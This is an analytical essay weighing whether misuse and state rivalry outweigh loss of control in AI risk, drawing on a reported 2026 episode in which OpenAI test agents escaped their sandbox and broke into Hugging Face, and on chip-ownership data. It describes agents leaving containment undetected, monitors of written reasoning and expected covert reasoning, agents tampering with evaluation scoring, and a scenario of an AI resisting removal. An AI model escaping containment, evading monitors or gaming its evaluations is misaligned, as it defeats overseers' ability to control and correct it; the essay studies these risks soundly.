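# AI as a Tool of States: Whether the Evidence Supports the State-Centred View of AI Risk

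## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The state-centred view of AI risk is the position that states and the firms under their authority are the actors that matter in explaining how AI affects security. It is widespread in security studies, and people who hold it usually treat AI as a tool. They think the dangers that deserve most attention are deliberate harm and rivalry between states, because governments and companies own the chips, decide which systems are used and hold the means of force. Critics answer that this leaves out the danger that AI systems will come to act outside anyone's control.

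A break-in in July 2026 fits either account. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that take many steps towards a goal with little human input, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, hold the company responsible, arguing that what a model does results from human decisions. They note that OpenAI staff noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May but shut nothing down, and they see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. Booth (2026), in the TIME report *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that observers regarded the break-in as the first real-world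 instance of a loss-of-control scenario. He quoted Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, asking what to expect of much stronger models if nobody can contain this one.

The two sides mostly agree on what happened here, but they disagree on whether to explain it by the choices of managers or by the behaviour of a system that no manager chose. Both explanations could be true, which is part of why the argument over AI as a tool is hard to settle.

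### States and tools

State-centrism, the older half of the view, comes from realism, the school of international relations that explains politics among nations by power and insecurity. Kenneth Waltz gave it its most influential form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that because no authority stands above states, each has to provide for its own safety, and the distribution of power among the strongest shapes how all of them behave. Waltz knew that companies and other bodies also act across borders, but he thought the major states set the terms for everyone else, much as a few big firms do in a market. His argument therefore holds as long as the major states remain the major actors.

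The claim also treats an AI system as a tool whose effects come from the people who build, own and use it. American law currently works on something like this assumption. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil points out that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. AI systems are not legal persons and owe nobody a duty of care, so a claimant has to show instead that the company or its staff were negligent. This helps explain why people so readily describe the incident in terms of negligence. But it is weak evidence about the agents themselves, since a court would ask the same question about the firm's conduct even if nobody could have steered them. Weil wants liability rules like those for keepers of wild animals, and his comparison also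 applies to the larger dispute, because a keeper's negligence in leaving a cage open doesn't mean that the escaped animal is under anyone's control.

A person can accept the tool framing without being state-centred, or be state-centred without accepting the tool framing. Nguyen and colleagues hold the tool framing about as firmly as anyone, yet the actors in their account are a company and its managers, and governments appear mainly as investigators. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of a growing imbalance between advances in what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them reliably. An analyst who thinks that only governments can correct this imbalance is state-centred but no longer sees AI as a mere tool. So evidence that AI agents disobey their operators counts against the tool framing but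 doesn't by itself show that states have ceased to matter, while evidence that AI companies can defy their governments would weaken state-centrism but not the tool framing.

### Misuse, competition and an older division

The argument is about the relative weight of three dangers. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state intentionally causes using AI. Interstate competition is harm that arises when states compete over AI or use it in their rivalry, such as arms races, escalation and war. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

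These do not exactly match the categories that writers on AI policy used a few years earlier. Around 2019, analysts commonly sorted the risks into misuse and accident, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structure, meaning the way a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their historical example was the European railway system of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to cause the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A useful test that goes with the example is to ask whose behaviour would have to change for the risk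 to fall. For misuse it is the malicious user's, and for an accident it is the engineer's. Where the cause is structural, replacing any one person leaves the risk about the same.

Misuse keeps its meaning in this scheme, and interstate competition falls mostly under structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a nuclear example. If AI lets one country track another's submarines and missiles, the threatened country may escalate early in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to strike back. AI will then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. But a government that plans an AI-enabled attack as part of a rivalry is also misusing AI, so an analyst could correctly file the attack under either misuse or structure.

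Loss of control can have structural causes, even though it resembles an accident in that it usually involves behaviour nobody intended. Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 had such causes. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death is an accident if classified by its immediate cause, and a product of competition if classified by the pressure behind it. A defender of the state-centred view who classifies cases by pressure will therefore find rivalry nearly everywhere, while a critic who classifies them by immediate cause will find misbehaving systems in the same cases.

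Negligence has no settled place in the scheme. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant put negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more practical here, because calling an event an accident describes what the system did and leaves open who is at fault.

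### What counts as losing control

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of loss of control from the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research: AI systems operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The second condition is demanding, and other definitions require less. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which it is enough that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

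The two wordings differ widely. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. This was already loss of control on a literal reading of the European code, but far from it under the Singapore wording, because people easily regained control. This report calls such smaller events unauthorized actions, meaning things an AI agent does that its operator did not permit, whether or not anyone loses control. The Hugging Face break-in also belongs in this category, because OpenAI was able to shut the models down, though slowly.

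Stix and colleagues sort such events into three degrees. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from regulation, legislation and expert reports, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The mildest degree, deviation, is harm that people can stop cheaply, such as the deleted database. Bounded loss of control covers events that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. It starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold from an American government risk assessment. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and staff pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded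 and four are strict. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation is not loss of control proper, and that nothing AI had done by 2025 qualified as loss of control.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Writers on catastrophe have little reason to invent low-damage scenarios, so the lack of them in their work is poor evidence about the limits of the concept. The paper also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), though it was meant to measure them separately. Its chart therefore cannot show an AI system that does little damage but that nobody can shut down, and one might expect to see such cases early on.

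How control is lost matters as well as how much is lost. Barrett and colleagues describe active loss of control as an AI system behaving in ways that undermine human control, for instance by evading the people who monitor it. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. For example, officials in a ministry might approve whatever a system recommends because checking takes too long. The ministry would still own the computers and sign the orders, so records of ownership and legal authority would not reveal the loss of control.

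Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain, fairly, that people who write about loss of control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. According to CNAS, OpenAI did not know for about a week in July 2026 that its models had reached Hugging Face, so it could not direct them. During that week the company still owned its servers, and the American government still had its courts and police. In much of the dispute between the state-centred view and its critics, one side means control through institutions such as courts, while the other means control over the AI agents themselves.

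### Four statements that evidence can test

The case for the state-centred view contains four statements, and it would take different evidence to shake each of them.

The control premise is that states and firms control compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), deployment and coercive force. Evidence against it would include large stocks of compute beyond any government's reach, capable models running where neither the developer nor any state can withdraw them, and AI agents that acquired computing power or money and kept it despite efforts to take it back. Data on chip ownership bears directly on this premise, but it does not show whether owners can steer what runs on their chips, which belongs to another of Chin and colleagues' levels of control.

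The record claim is that the serious harm AI has done so far comes mostly from misuse and interstate competition. Overturning it would take cases of harm, comparable in number or scale, that nobody intended and that rivalry did not produce. A shortage of such cases is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because some may go unreported. Booth notes that new laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and smaller failures inside a company may never become public. The count also depends on how loss of control is defined. If the definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control, it almost automatically excludes every incident from which people have recovered.

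The dominance claim is that because states and firms control AI, misuse and interstate competition are the main ways AI causes serious harm. The argument depends mostly on this step, and the conclusion does not follow from the control premise alone. People own and drive nearly all cars, yet most road deaths are unintended. Uber's engineers had full control of their emergency brake. The inference also requires that whoever owns and deploys an AI system can get it to do what they want. Serious harm that nobody intended, from a system whose owner kept its chips and legal authority over it throughout, would count against the inference. Experiments showing that AI systems disobey clear instructions more often as they grow more capable, or in ways that are harder to detect, would weaken the further premise.

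Defenders of the state-centred framing can fall back on what might be called the absorption claim, that the framing can explain any other event. They can attribute a break-in by AI agents to a firm's negligence, and the negligence to the race between firms or between states. No single event can refute this claim, because some human decision precedes everything an AI system does. That should worry its defenders, because a description that fits every possible event gives no guidance about which events to expect.

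The absorption claim can still be tested by the advice that follows from it. If negligence fully explains the harm, then precautions that engineers already knew would have prevented it. The people Booth interviewed disagree about this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told him that sandboxes, the software enclosures in which companies test AI systems, are notoriously insecure, and that an enclosure with a link to a download service was never truly sealed; nuclear plants often cut such systems off physically. An unnamed OpenAI employee told him that nobody can patch every route that a creative AI system might find. Repeated failures at operators who had taken the kind of precautions Khlaaf describes would count against the absorption claim, and failures that such precautions would plainly have prevented count in its favour.

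### The weak version and the strong version

These claims also need a time frame. The weak version of the state-centred view is that it is true today, at the end of 2026. The strong version is that it will stay true as AI systems become more capable. Ownership figures and incident records can support the weak version directly. They support the strong version only if there is also reason to think that states and firms will still be able to steer the systems they own, and no 2026 figure provides that reason.

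One can accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Stix and colleagues come close to doing so. They put every event up to 2025 below the threshold of loss of control, but they expect commercial and strategic pressure to push people into giving AI systems more access, more permissions and higher-stakes work, until loss of control becomes possible. A single alarming incident does not refute the weak version, as critics sometimes suggest, because the weak version is about where most of the harm comes from. Such an incident bears on the strong version only so far as it belongs to a trend. The weak version is reason enough for a government to spend most of this year's budget on misuse and rivalry, but only the strong version would justify spending nothing on preparing for loss of control.

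## The argument that those who control AI determine its dangers

Defenders of the strong version of the state-centred view have an argument that owners will go on steering AI systems, although they rarely write it out in steps. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Scarcity: an advanced AI system cannot run without inputs that are hard to come by, mainly chips, data centres, electricity and the money to pay for them.
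2. Ownership: states, and firms under their authority, hold those inputs.
3. Access: an AI system can change the world outside its own computer only through access that people give it, for example to a network, a bank account or a weapon.
4. Withdrawal: whoever holds the inputs or grants the access can take them back when the system does something they don't want.
5. Conclusion: when AI does serious harm, the people who control it either meant the harm or neglected to prevent it.

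Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how clever the system is. An AI that could outwit every engineer would still stop when somebody cut the power. Nor does the argument depend on the owners being wise or kind, since they could still do terrible things on purpose. It also supports putting states above firms, because a government can order a company to shut a data centre and send the police if the company refuses.

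But the conclusion is weaker than the dominance claim. It covers dangers that arise from neglect, and a company could neglect its safeguards until it permanently lost control of its AI. To reach the dominance claim, a defender has to add the care premise that owners will seldom be careless enough to cause a catastrophe, presumably because they would suffer from it too. Without this premise, the argument shows who is to blame for a catastrophe but not which kind to expect.

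### Three defenders and their reasons

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, is one of the best-known statements in security studies of the view that AI is a tool. Horowitz called AI an enabler, closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to any single weapon. It can steer vehicles without a driver, sift intelligence and help commanders coordinate their forces, and in each case the military effect depends on how an organisation uses it. If commercial firms drive progress, he expected the technology to spread quickly and any country's lead to be short. If the important systems are purely military and hard to copy, the leader could keep its advantage for longer.

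Horowitz's theory is about power among states. It gives good support to the idea that AI's effects pass through organisations, but very little to the idea that an organisation can stop a system that misbehaves, a question Horowitz was not trying to answer.

The fullest defence of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did. Their case rests on a distinction between capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they deny that power has to rise with it. People who fear superintelligence tend to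 assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they work on giving those systems good goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from gaining power.

They rely partly on ordinary engineering, which can give a program only the access its task needs (least privilege), monitor what it does, and use circuit breakers to halt it when it crosses a set threshold. They also rely on how organisations adopt technology, because a system has to work reliably in minor settings before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order so literally that it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone would consider giving it more important work.

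Narayanan and Kapoor's position is far from the state-centred view. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they think need separate study. They worry less about governments than about companies using AI in ways that widen inequality. They also doubt the premise that powerful AI will be scarce. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost is insignificant for a state or a rich organisation, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making such models easier and less expensive to build. They therefore think that restricting powerful AI to a few holders is unworkable.

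This makes their reasons awkward to combine with the scarcity step. Withdrawing the inputs is fairly simple when few people hold them, but if many do, one owner's decision to stop does not stop the others, and the argument has to rely on nearly all of them being careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted the emphasis of their replies to critics. In September 2025 they published a guide to their position in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. In it they responded to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Alexander thought the disagreement depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it didn't, because the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system and no improvement in its design can remove them. They wrote that controlling AI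 without first aligning it, meaning without making it pursue the goals its makers intended, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. If the external limits hold whatever the design, it is hard to see why self-improvement would make the thesis less likely to be right.

A year later, after the Hugging Face break-in, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) described control as "not a solved problem". It maintains that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in developing new methods, turning existing research into usable tools and changing companies so that staff use those tools. It argues that companies should be liable for what their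 agents do, and describes its outlook as cautiously optimistic. The two statements are compatible, since control could be easy to achieve without having been achieved yet. Still, control that depends on enough people investing in it is much weaker support for the strong version than control that comes easily.

In *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues partly from the claim that AI lacks real goals. If he is right, an AI cannot want power for itself, and any ambition in its behaviour must have come from the people who built or used it. The view of AI as a tool would then hold at any level of capability, even without monitors or circuit breakers.

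However, AI may cause harm without having real goals. On Huemer's premise, a chess program has no real wish to win, but it still wins. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the question of whether a machine has desires from the question of which actions its optimisation favours. A system may select actions that bring it more resources, keep it running or give it more freedom simply because they improve its chances of completing a task. The paper adds that not every capable AI must therefore seek power, so this argument does not prove that AI is dangerous.

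*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) makes a similar point with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a Cornell student released in November 1988. It infected about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, and did far more damage than the student had planned. Someone who shares Huemer's premise can reply that the worm still traces back to one careless student. That is true, but in that case the student's carelessness explains the harm, and the worm's lack of goals did not prevent it.

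Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the systems will become that powerful. Huemer's step about goals is a reason to doubt that powerful systems would turn on people. Horowitz's theory challenges neither premise. Refuting one defence therefore doesn't refute the others, but the three also don't confirm one another, because they don't support the same step.

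### Owning a system and determining what it does

Even if scarcity and ownership both hold, which the next section checks against data on chips and deployed models, an owner's wishes might still fail to shape what the system does. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example that is awkward for the argument. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Epic owned the tool and hospitals chose to use it, but neither wanted these results.

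Narayanan and Kapoor use this story to explain why people adopt complex AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. But the system passed its early tests, which counts against their claim that unreliable systems fail them. They could answer that the fault came to light once doctors used the tool, and that doctors still made the decisions. That answer is reasonable for a tool that does not hide its faults.

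A system that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some of it. They think defenders have the advantage, because developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for deception. How long that advantage will last is an empirical question, and their essay offers reasons for hope more than measurements.

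Owning AI systems can also fail to give control over what happens when several owners' systems interact. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Every trading firm owned its programs and could have switched them off, but no firm controlled how the programs interacted. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. These offer some support to defenders of the argument, as a fairly good example of institutions learning to control fast machines.

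The July 2026 break-in is a more direct test of the access step. No human approved the agents' way out, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they did not copy themselves elsewhere. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, kept running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI therefore kept control of the inputs even though its limits on access failed.

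How this affects the argument depends on the meaning of "access that people give it". If the phrase covers only access that somebody decided to grant, the step is false, because nobody decided to let the agents into Hugging Face. If it also covers every gap that somebody failed to close, the step becomes another form of the absorption claim and would apply equally to any burglary.

Defenders of the argument will say that this gap was obvious, and many observers agree. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that these observers saw OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" as an attempt to shift blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. This is a good reply for the July incident, but it works for later systems only if their owners will be able to find the gaps that those systems could find.

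### Noticing in time and being able to afford to stop

An owner can use the power to withdraw an AI system only after noticing that something is wrong, and must act before the harm becomes irreversible. The owner must also be willing to accept the losses that stopping would bring.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that owners would notice the early growth of an AI on its way to dominance. In an exchange that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he objects that superintelligence can't explain why they missed it, since the AI isn't yet superintelligent at that stage. The reply is that no superintelligence is needed, because developers don't know what their models can do before training, during it, or for some time afterwards. An essay in Noema is closer to Hanson's view. It argues that any path to extinction by rogue AI passes through a number of checkpoints, which would help people see when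 a hypothetical danger had become pressing.

The summer's episode at OpenAI gives each side some support. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that, according to the public account, automated monitors reading the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. A warning was therefore possible, as Hanson would expect, but the monitors were not running during the tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who was troubled that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks".

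There had been earlier signs of the same weakness. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, ran tabletop exercises in which participants acted out a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. An exercise partly reflects its designers' assumptions, so this is weak evidence alone, but the July break-in makes it somewhat stronger.

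Defenders of the argument are right that leaving a monitor switched off is clear neglect, and that switching it on next time is presumably easy. But this reply holds only as long as the monitors work. These monitors read what a model writes while it reasons, and the newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that many people in AI safety expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If that happens, an owner could run every available monitor and still find out about a problem too late.

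Cost raises a different problem, which arises even when the owner knows everything. Suppose that carrying on with a system is worth V to its owner, and that it will cause a harm L with probability p. The owner would bear only a share s of that harm, so a purely self-interested owner stops only if

p × s × L > V.

In an invented example, a harm of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and carrying on is worth 5. The expected harm to everyone is 10, so stopping is better overall. But if the owner would bear only a tenth of the harm, their expected loss is 1, so they carry on. The care premise therefore fails even though the owner has no malice and has overlooked nothing.

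Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and garment making, in which firms passed the costs of poor safety on to other people until regulation made the firms bear them. They think regulation would work for AI too, and their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation and the best safety outcomes, pulled ahead. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

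Social media went differently, by their own account. People can seldom trace its harms to a fault in a particular product, and regulators were slow to act. AI agents that break into computers probably fall between the two cases. Blame is fairly clear once investigators know which system broke in, but Hugging Face at first didn't know who or what had attacked it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a company could be so large that its failure might bring down civilisation. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic loss of data. They see the concentration of power as the real problem and want to prevent it by spreading AI more widely. That would limit the damage any one owner could do, but more owners would have to be careful.

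Some American politicians don't assume that companies can always withdraw their AIs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their AIs quickly, including in a loss-of-control scenario. Such a law would be largely unnecessary if every company could already do this.

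The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all called for slower development, and that their agreement has met with some scepticism. Any of these firms could slow down alone, so a public appeal makes most sense if a firm that did so would expect to fall behind the others. This kind of race can itself lead to loss of control, as discussed later under security studies.

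### Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on history. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working before they gained much. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow such patterns unless there is specific evidence that it won't.

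One critical essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Another, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what people will do if machines replace brains too. On this view, "normal" is the wrong word for a technology that could replace humans in much of what they do.

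These objections matter more for jobs and economic growth than for control. Earlier machines did not look for ways around their safeguards, and this narrower difference matters for control. A fuse, for example, protects a house because the current cannot find another route once the fuse blows. The Indian Express article describes agents that, when they could not complete tasks as intended, looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation, including interfering with how it scored them.

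The Foundation for American Innovation's essay on normal accidents nevertheless defends the historical comparison, likening the break-in to the Morris worm. It argues that people should expect and even welcome such incidents, because a harmless shock leads institutions to prepare for worse ones. The 1988 worm did lead to the creation of a dedicated computer emergency response team. The larger danger the essay describes, following Ball, is that malicious people will deliberately deploy swarms of agents much better equipped than OpenAI's were. This concern is also state-centred, or at least about misuse.

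People can learn from accidents only if they survive the first really bad one. They could with computer worms, steamboats and aircraft, but by definition nobody recovers from strict loss of control. Defenders' best answer is that smaller failures will come first and leave time to learn, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect faulty systems to fail in less critical settings. The events of July 2026 fit that hope fairly well. But the answer depends on owners acting on the small failures, and on the large one not arriving by a route that the small ones never revealed.

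Narayanan and Kapoor say that the right comparison for civilian AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power because the country that runs a plant suffers the worst of an accident there. The comparison seems reasonable for the cases it covers, but rivalry between states falls on the weapons side, which their essay sets aside.

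### What ten quiet years can show

Even if the steps of the argument are disputable, its defenders can still point out that AI has caused plenty of harm through misuse and no catastrophe through loss of control. It doesn't follow that misuse is the larger danger, as some illustrative arithmetic shows.

Suppose misuse causes 100 units of harm every year, and a loss-of-control catastrophe would cause 1,000,000 units. The expected annual harm from the catastrophe is its annual probability times 1,000,000, so loss of control is the larger danger in expectation only if that probability is above 1 in 10,000.

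Now suppose that ten years have passed without a catastrophe. If the probability is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest p that fits the record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If the annual probability were above about 26%, a quiet decade would happen less than one time in twenty. The record therefore rules out little except probabilities higher than that. The break-even point of 1 in 10,000 is about 2,600 times lower.

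| Annual probability of catastrophe | Chance of ten quiet years | Expected harm per year, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 59.9% | 50,000 |
| 26% | about 5% | about 260,000 |

Someone who puts the annual probability at 1 in 10,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100 disagree a hundredfold about the expected harm. Both would have predicted a quiet decade with at least 90% confidence, so a quiet decade gives neither of them much reason to change their mind. It would take about 30,000 quiet years to lower the upper bound on the annual probability to 1 in 10,000.

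The formula assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely because AI systems have changed a great deal in ten years. Years in which AI could do little on its own are weak evidence about agents that can browse and write code. If only the last two years count, the bound rises to about 78%. Including near misses would make the record more informative if people knew how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe, but nobody has that figure for AI.

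The arithmetic shows only that counting incidents cannot settle which danger is larger. It does not show that loss of control is the larger one, because the figure of a million units is invented. With a catastrophe of 10,000 units, the break-even probability would be 1 in 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of reasoning. Insurers can price car accidents using records of past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. There are no comparable records or known rules for AI catastrophe, so they think that estimates of its probability are personal judgments, which vary by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of anyone who announces that the probability is 10%, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that it is below 1 in 10,000, as the dominance claim requires on these figures.

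They also call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent) a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero, and that research could find out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its uncertainty comes from how the future will unfold, and more study will not remove much of it.

The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but it doesn't make a speculative risk small. Suppose someone is 90% sure that loss of control is impossible, and thinks that if it is possible, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Their overall probability for next year is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers resolved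 the uncertainty by measuring its path more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks too, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the word "speculative" suggests.

The same limit applies to the catastrophes that security scholars take most seriously. The last direct war between great powers was the Korean War, which ended in 1953, if China counted as a great power by then. The 73 years without another such war bound its annual probability below about 4%. If such a war caused a loss of 1,000,000 units, a 4% probability would mean an expected loss of 40,000 units a year, or 400 times the misuse in the example. Biologists first moved genes between organisms in the laboratory in the early 1970s, and scientists have not established that any pandemic since then came from an engineered pathogen. About 53 years without an established case bound the annual probability of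 such a pandemic below about 5.5%. Both bounds are far above 1 in 10,000, so a defender who dismisses loss of control because it has never happened would have to dismiss engineered pandemics for the same reason, and could hardly be confident about the risk of war between great powers in the nuclear age.

Defenders of the argument have other grounds for taking great-power war and biological catastrophe seriously. Great powers fought one another often before 1945, so historians can estimate a rate, though they must still judge how much nuclear weapons changed it. States have also run biological weapons programmes, which are evidence of who would start a biological catastrophe and how. The comparable evidence for loss of control is how AI systems behave when their owners try to direct or stop them.

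## Data and cases on who controls chips and deployed models

How easily owners could withdraw an AI system's inputs depends on who they are and how many there are. Researchers can roughly estimate chip ownership. It is harder to measure whether governments can make the owners comply, and the best evidence comes from the few occasions when a government tried.

### Who owns the chips

In 2019 the world's most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 chips for about $7 billion. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces this change through a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The dataset includes systems that used AI chips and, when they started up, had at least 1% of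 the performance of the leading system at the time.

Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The performance of the best company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the best public ones 1.9-fold. If both rates held, the ratio between the two would grow about sixfold every five years. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%, while long-established supercomputing powers such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had very little.

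The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, because owners report it unevenly. Google, for example, uses its own chips in-house and publishes little about them. If a sample covers 15% of the total and the United States holds three quarters of the sample, that alone proves only a US share of at least 11% of the total. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but this is their judgment.

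Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reaches a similar result from chip sales instead of announcements about data centres. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, and the figure leaves out other American owners such as xAI, so the true American share is presumably higher. The two estimates are not fully independent, since some of Pilz's co-authors work at Epoch. They also differ slightly in what they measure, because Pilz and colleagues sorted machines by location, whereas Epoch sorts chips by owner. Still, only large errors in both would overturn the conclusion that a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

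Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to the company that owns it, even if another company rents it, so it does not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic decides how to train its model, Claude, but Amazon or Google could cut off its computing power, and Google builds a competing model. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of how much compute the leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

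These figures suggest that a small number of firms, most of them in one country, control compute. They offer little direct evidence of control by states. Even Epoch's category for China covers companies based there, and Epoch warns that it does not mean the Chinese government owns the chips. If states control compute, they do so through their authority over the firms.

### Narrow points in the supply of chips

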